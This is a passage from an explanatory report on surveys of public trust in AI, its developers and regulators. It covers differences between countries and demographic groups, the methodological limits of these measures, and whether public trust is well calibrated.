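Trust in AI's answers is also distinct from trust in the organisations that develop and use it. Gillespie and colleagues asked how much confidence people had in various organisations to do this in the public's best interests. The table shows the share of respondents with moderate or high confidence, with countries grouped by the International Monetary Fund's classification.

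| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutions | 85% | 88% |
| Healthcare institutions | 78% | 80% |
| Big technology companies | 64% | 84% |
| Other commercial organisations | 60% | 75% |
| Government | 58% | 65% |

AI companies do worse when pollsters ask for a general opinion of them. In a British poll from autumn 2026, about three in five people had a negative view of AI firms (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). Tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular (YouGov, *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*). People can dislike a company and still trust its product, as many airline passengers do.

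Individual leaders are trusted even less, at least among young Americans. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Generation Lab poll for CNBC of over 1,000 US adults aged 18 to 34. It asked "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" and named nine executives. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 35% trusting him. Palantir's Alex Karp did worst, with 81% choosing "don't trust", compared with 69% for OpenAI's Sam Altman. Some respondents were probably judging these men's politics or wealth, and others may not have known who all of them were. A question without names, such as YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), avoids these problems but leaves each respondent to decide which leaders it covers.

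Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In the 2025 Ipsos survey, an average of 54% of respondents trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. At about the same time, in spring 2025, Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI "effectively", 13 points above the Ipsos figure. The difference may come from asking about "effectively" rather than "responsibly", or from how the two pollsters found their respondents.

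Americans' trust in government also depends on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%, according to AP-NORC (2026). Trust in AI regulators could shift in the same way even if the regulators don't change how they regulate AI.

People can trust a government in one role and not another. Ipsos found that 66% of Colombians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, but in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, at least half lacked confidence in the government to develop and use AI in the public interest.

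### Why use can rise while trust stays low

Use of AI has grown while these attitudes have stayed mixed or got worse. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed twice, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the public's willingness to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. AP-NORC found that the share of US adults who use chatbots daily rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Half of people in Britain use AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

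Use of AI can rise while trust in it falls, even though Gillespie and colleagues also found that people who trust AI more use it more (a correlation of 0.48). Suppose that 40 people in 100 use AI at first, and that 70% of users and 40% of non-users are willing to rely on it. In total, 52 people (28 + 24) are willing to rely on it. Two years later, 60 people use it, but the shares willing to rely on it have fallen to 55% of users and 25% of non-users, for a total of 43 people (33 + 10). Users trust AI more than non-users do in both years, although use has risen and overall trust has fallen.

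Distrust also doesn't seem to keep most non-users away from AI. Among employees who never used AI at work, 58% said it wasn't helpful, required or used for their work, and only 12% said they didn't trust it. If distrust rarely stops people, use can grow without trust growing first, for example because a new tool is useful or an employer has paid for it. About half of employees also felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI.

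A low score on a trust question does not guarantee careful use. A wary person could use AI safely by keeping it to low-stakes tasks or checking its answers, but many users don't check. Two-thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

### Why trust is higher in emerging economies

In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. The highest figure was 79%, in Nigeria, and the lowest were 28% in Japan and 25% in Finland. The contrast was similar in the 2025 Trust Barometer by the communications firm Edelman, where 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. But countries within the same group also vary a lot. Poland counts as an emerging economy, and only 41% of Poles were willing to trust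 AI, a smaller share than in Norway or Spain.

Part of the gap could come from who answers online surveys. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 87% of the Indian sample and 78% of the Nigerian sample had a university degree. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for age and education, so younger and better-educated samples don't fully explain it. But statistical controls can't recover the views of people the survey hardly reached, such as Indians without degrees or internet access.

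The remaining difference could have several explanations. People in emerging economies are more likely to report some training or education in AI (50%, compared with 32% in advanced economies). They also expect more benefit from AI and have more confidence in the institutions around it. Across the 47 national averages in the report, trust has a correlation of about 0.85 with the share of people who have had AI training, 0.74 with expected benefits and 0.91 with the belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate. These correlations are too close, and the countries differ in too many other ways, for national averages to show which explanation matters most.

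Gillespie and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by fitting a statistical model to individual answers. The link with trust was 0.62 for institutional factors (confidence in organisations and in existing safeguards), 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for AI knowledge and training, and −0.08 for perceived risks. They conclude that institutions are the strongest driver of trust.

This probably overstates the role of institutions. One question about safeguards was whether there were enough of them to make the respondent feel comfortable with the use of AI, which is close to asking whether the respondent trusts it. People also answered everything in one sitting, so a generally positive view of AI would raise all the scores together. And 83% of respondents weren't aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, so their views on whether the laws were adequate must mostly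 have reflected a general impression. Trust in AI could have produced that impression as easily as the impression produced trust. The researchers caution that their data can't establish causes.

Some countries don't fit the institutional explanation. Only 33% of Hungarians trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with 67% of Chileans, but average trust in AI was about the same in both countries (4.1 and 4.0 out of 7). Hungary doesn't fit the explanation from experience either. Only 19% of Hungarians had any AI training, compared with half of Lithuanians, yet Hungarians trusted AI more.

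### Whether people just answer differently

People in some countries may agree with survey statements more readily, or choose higher numbers on rating scales, whatever the subject. This could make measured trust differ between countries even when people hold the same attitude.

The survey provides a partial test, because a general habit of choosing high numbers should raise scores for AI's risks as well as its benefits. On five-point scales, national scores for expected benefits average 3.8 in emerging economies and 3.3 in advanced ones, while those for perceived risks average about 3.45 in both. People in emerging economies may be less concerned about risks than people in advanced ones, and their answering habits may hide this. But a habit that added the same amount to both scores wouldn't change the difference between benefits and risks, which is half a point more favourable in emerging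 economies.

The figures on confidence in organisations also suggest that a habit of choosing high numbers does not fully explain the difference between emerging and advanced economies. People in emerging economies were 20 points more likely than those in advanced ones to have at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, but only two or three points more likely to have it in universities and healthcare institutions. Such a habit should have raised all of these figures. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to answers already being near the top of the scale, but the pattern was similar for high confidence alone, where no group was above 58%.

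Answering habits may explain more of the results in some countries than in others. In Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico, people gave high scores to both benefits (3.9) and risks (3.7 or 3.8). A tendency to agree would produce this pattern, though people there may simply have strong views on both. In Nigeria, Egypt and China, people scored benefits high and risks fairly low. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, and subtracting one score from another wouldn't remove that effect.

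Experiments can avoid the problem by measuring what people do. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2025) had people in Japan and the United States play economic games for money, in which they could cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Americans exploited AI partners more than human ones, while people in Japan treated the two about equally. Stated trust would not have predicted this, since people in Japan report less trust in AI than Americans do. However, the games measured how people treat an AI more than whether they expect it to be right.

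A better experiment for this purpose would give people in several countries the same AI adviser, with the same accuracy, and pay them for right answers. Researchers could then see whether people in high-trust countries switch to its advice more often. Pollsters could more cheaply ask everyone to rate their trust in the same described system, such as one that is right 80% of the time. If Nigerians rated that system higher than Finns did, part of the difference in their answers about AI in general would probably come from how they use the scale.

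### Age, gender, income, education and AI knowledge

Trust in AI can differ as much between groups of people as between groups of countries. The table gives the share of each group willing to trust AI in Gillespie and colleagues' survey. The last column roughly converts each gap into standard deviations, assuming that trust follows a bell curve. By the same conversion, the gap between emerging and advanced economies is about 0.5 standard deviations.

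| Comparison | Willing to trust AI | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| High or low income | 69% or 32% | 1.0 |
| AI training or none | 60% or 37% | 0.6 |
| University education or none | 52% or 39% | 0.3 |
| Aged 18–34 or 55 and over | 51% or 38% | 0.3 |

These gaps overlap because the researchers looked at one characteristic at a time. For example, young people, graduates and high earners are all more likely to have had AI training. The comparisons also pool all 47 countries. The average respondent was 38 in Nigeria and 53 in Japan, so part of the apparent effect of age is a difference between countries.

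The income gap is the largest and may be the least reliable. People placed their own household on a scale from 1 (the lowest income group) to 10 (the highest), so anyone who tends to choose high numbers would look both richer and more trusting. Some of the gap is probably real, since people with more money may have better tools and less to fear from losing a job.

Few of these differences have been shown to hold after controlling for other factors. The difference between emerging and advanced economies remained after controlling for age and education. The model described above also accounted for trust, knowledge, expected benefits, risks and institutions. In that model, university education and living in an emerging economy each had an effect of 0.03 or less on acceptance of AI. This suggests that education affects acceptance mostly through those other factors. AI knowledge and training were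 still modestly associated with trust (0.11), but people who already trust AI may be more willing to take a course in it.

Gillespie and colleagues report no differences between men and women on any key measure, but they ignored effects below a set size to avoid reporting trivial differences in a very large sample. For two groups of equal size, the cut-off is about 0.35 standard deviations, so a gender gap almost as large as the gaps for age and education could have gone unreported.

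*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults in the United States are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern is rising among the young, who worry about losing jobs to it. These results may be compatible with findings that young people trust AI, because a 22-year-old can think that AI gives good answers and fear it for that reason.

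### Personality and the propensity to trust

Large surveys rarely measure personality, so the evidence on it comes from smaller studies. Jan-Philipp Stein and colleagues (2024) found that agreeable people had more positive attitudes to AI, while people inclined to believe conspiracy theories had more negative ones. The study measured attitudes to AI in general rather than trust in a particular system.

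Researchers measure propensity to trust by asking people about machines in general, such as whether they usually trust them until given a reason not to. Propensity seems to be a weak predictor of how people treat a specific answer. In Kopka and colleagues' study of AI health advice, it was barely related to whether people switched to the AI's advice, and trust in the specific advice was a better predictor.

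A company that wants to know who will follow its chatbot's advice would learn more by asking people about the advice than by testing their personalities. A person's general propensity to trust may be more useful for predicting who tries a new system, since people have little else to go on at that stage.

### Whether the public trusts AI too much

None of these surveys can show whether people trust AI too much or too little, because the pollsters asked about AI in general, or a broad use of it, rather than a system with measured accuracy. Someone who chooses 4 out of 7 might trust a chatbot too much on children's medicines and a driverless taxi too little on city streets, and neither error would be visible in the average.

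Trends in survey results also don't show whether trust has become better calibrated. Willingness to rely on AI fell between 2022 and 2024, and Gillespie and colleagues suggest this was because people had learned more about its limitations. If people had expected too much in 2022, the fall was an improvement. But language models also improved over those two years, so if people's trust had been about right in 2022, the fall left them trusting AI too little.

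Pollsters could better measure whether public trust is calibrated by asking about a specific system and task. For example, they could ask a representative sample how many of 100 common questions about medicines a particular chatbot would answer correctly, and have pharmacists mark its answers to those questions in the same week. If people's average guess was 70 and the chatbot got 93 right, the public would be undertrusting it on that task. The poll would not show whether people could identify the seven wrong answers, because testing that would require an experiment.
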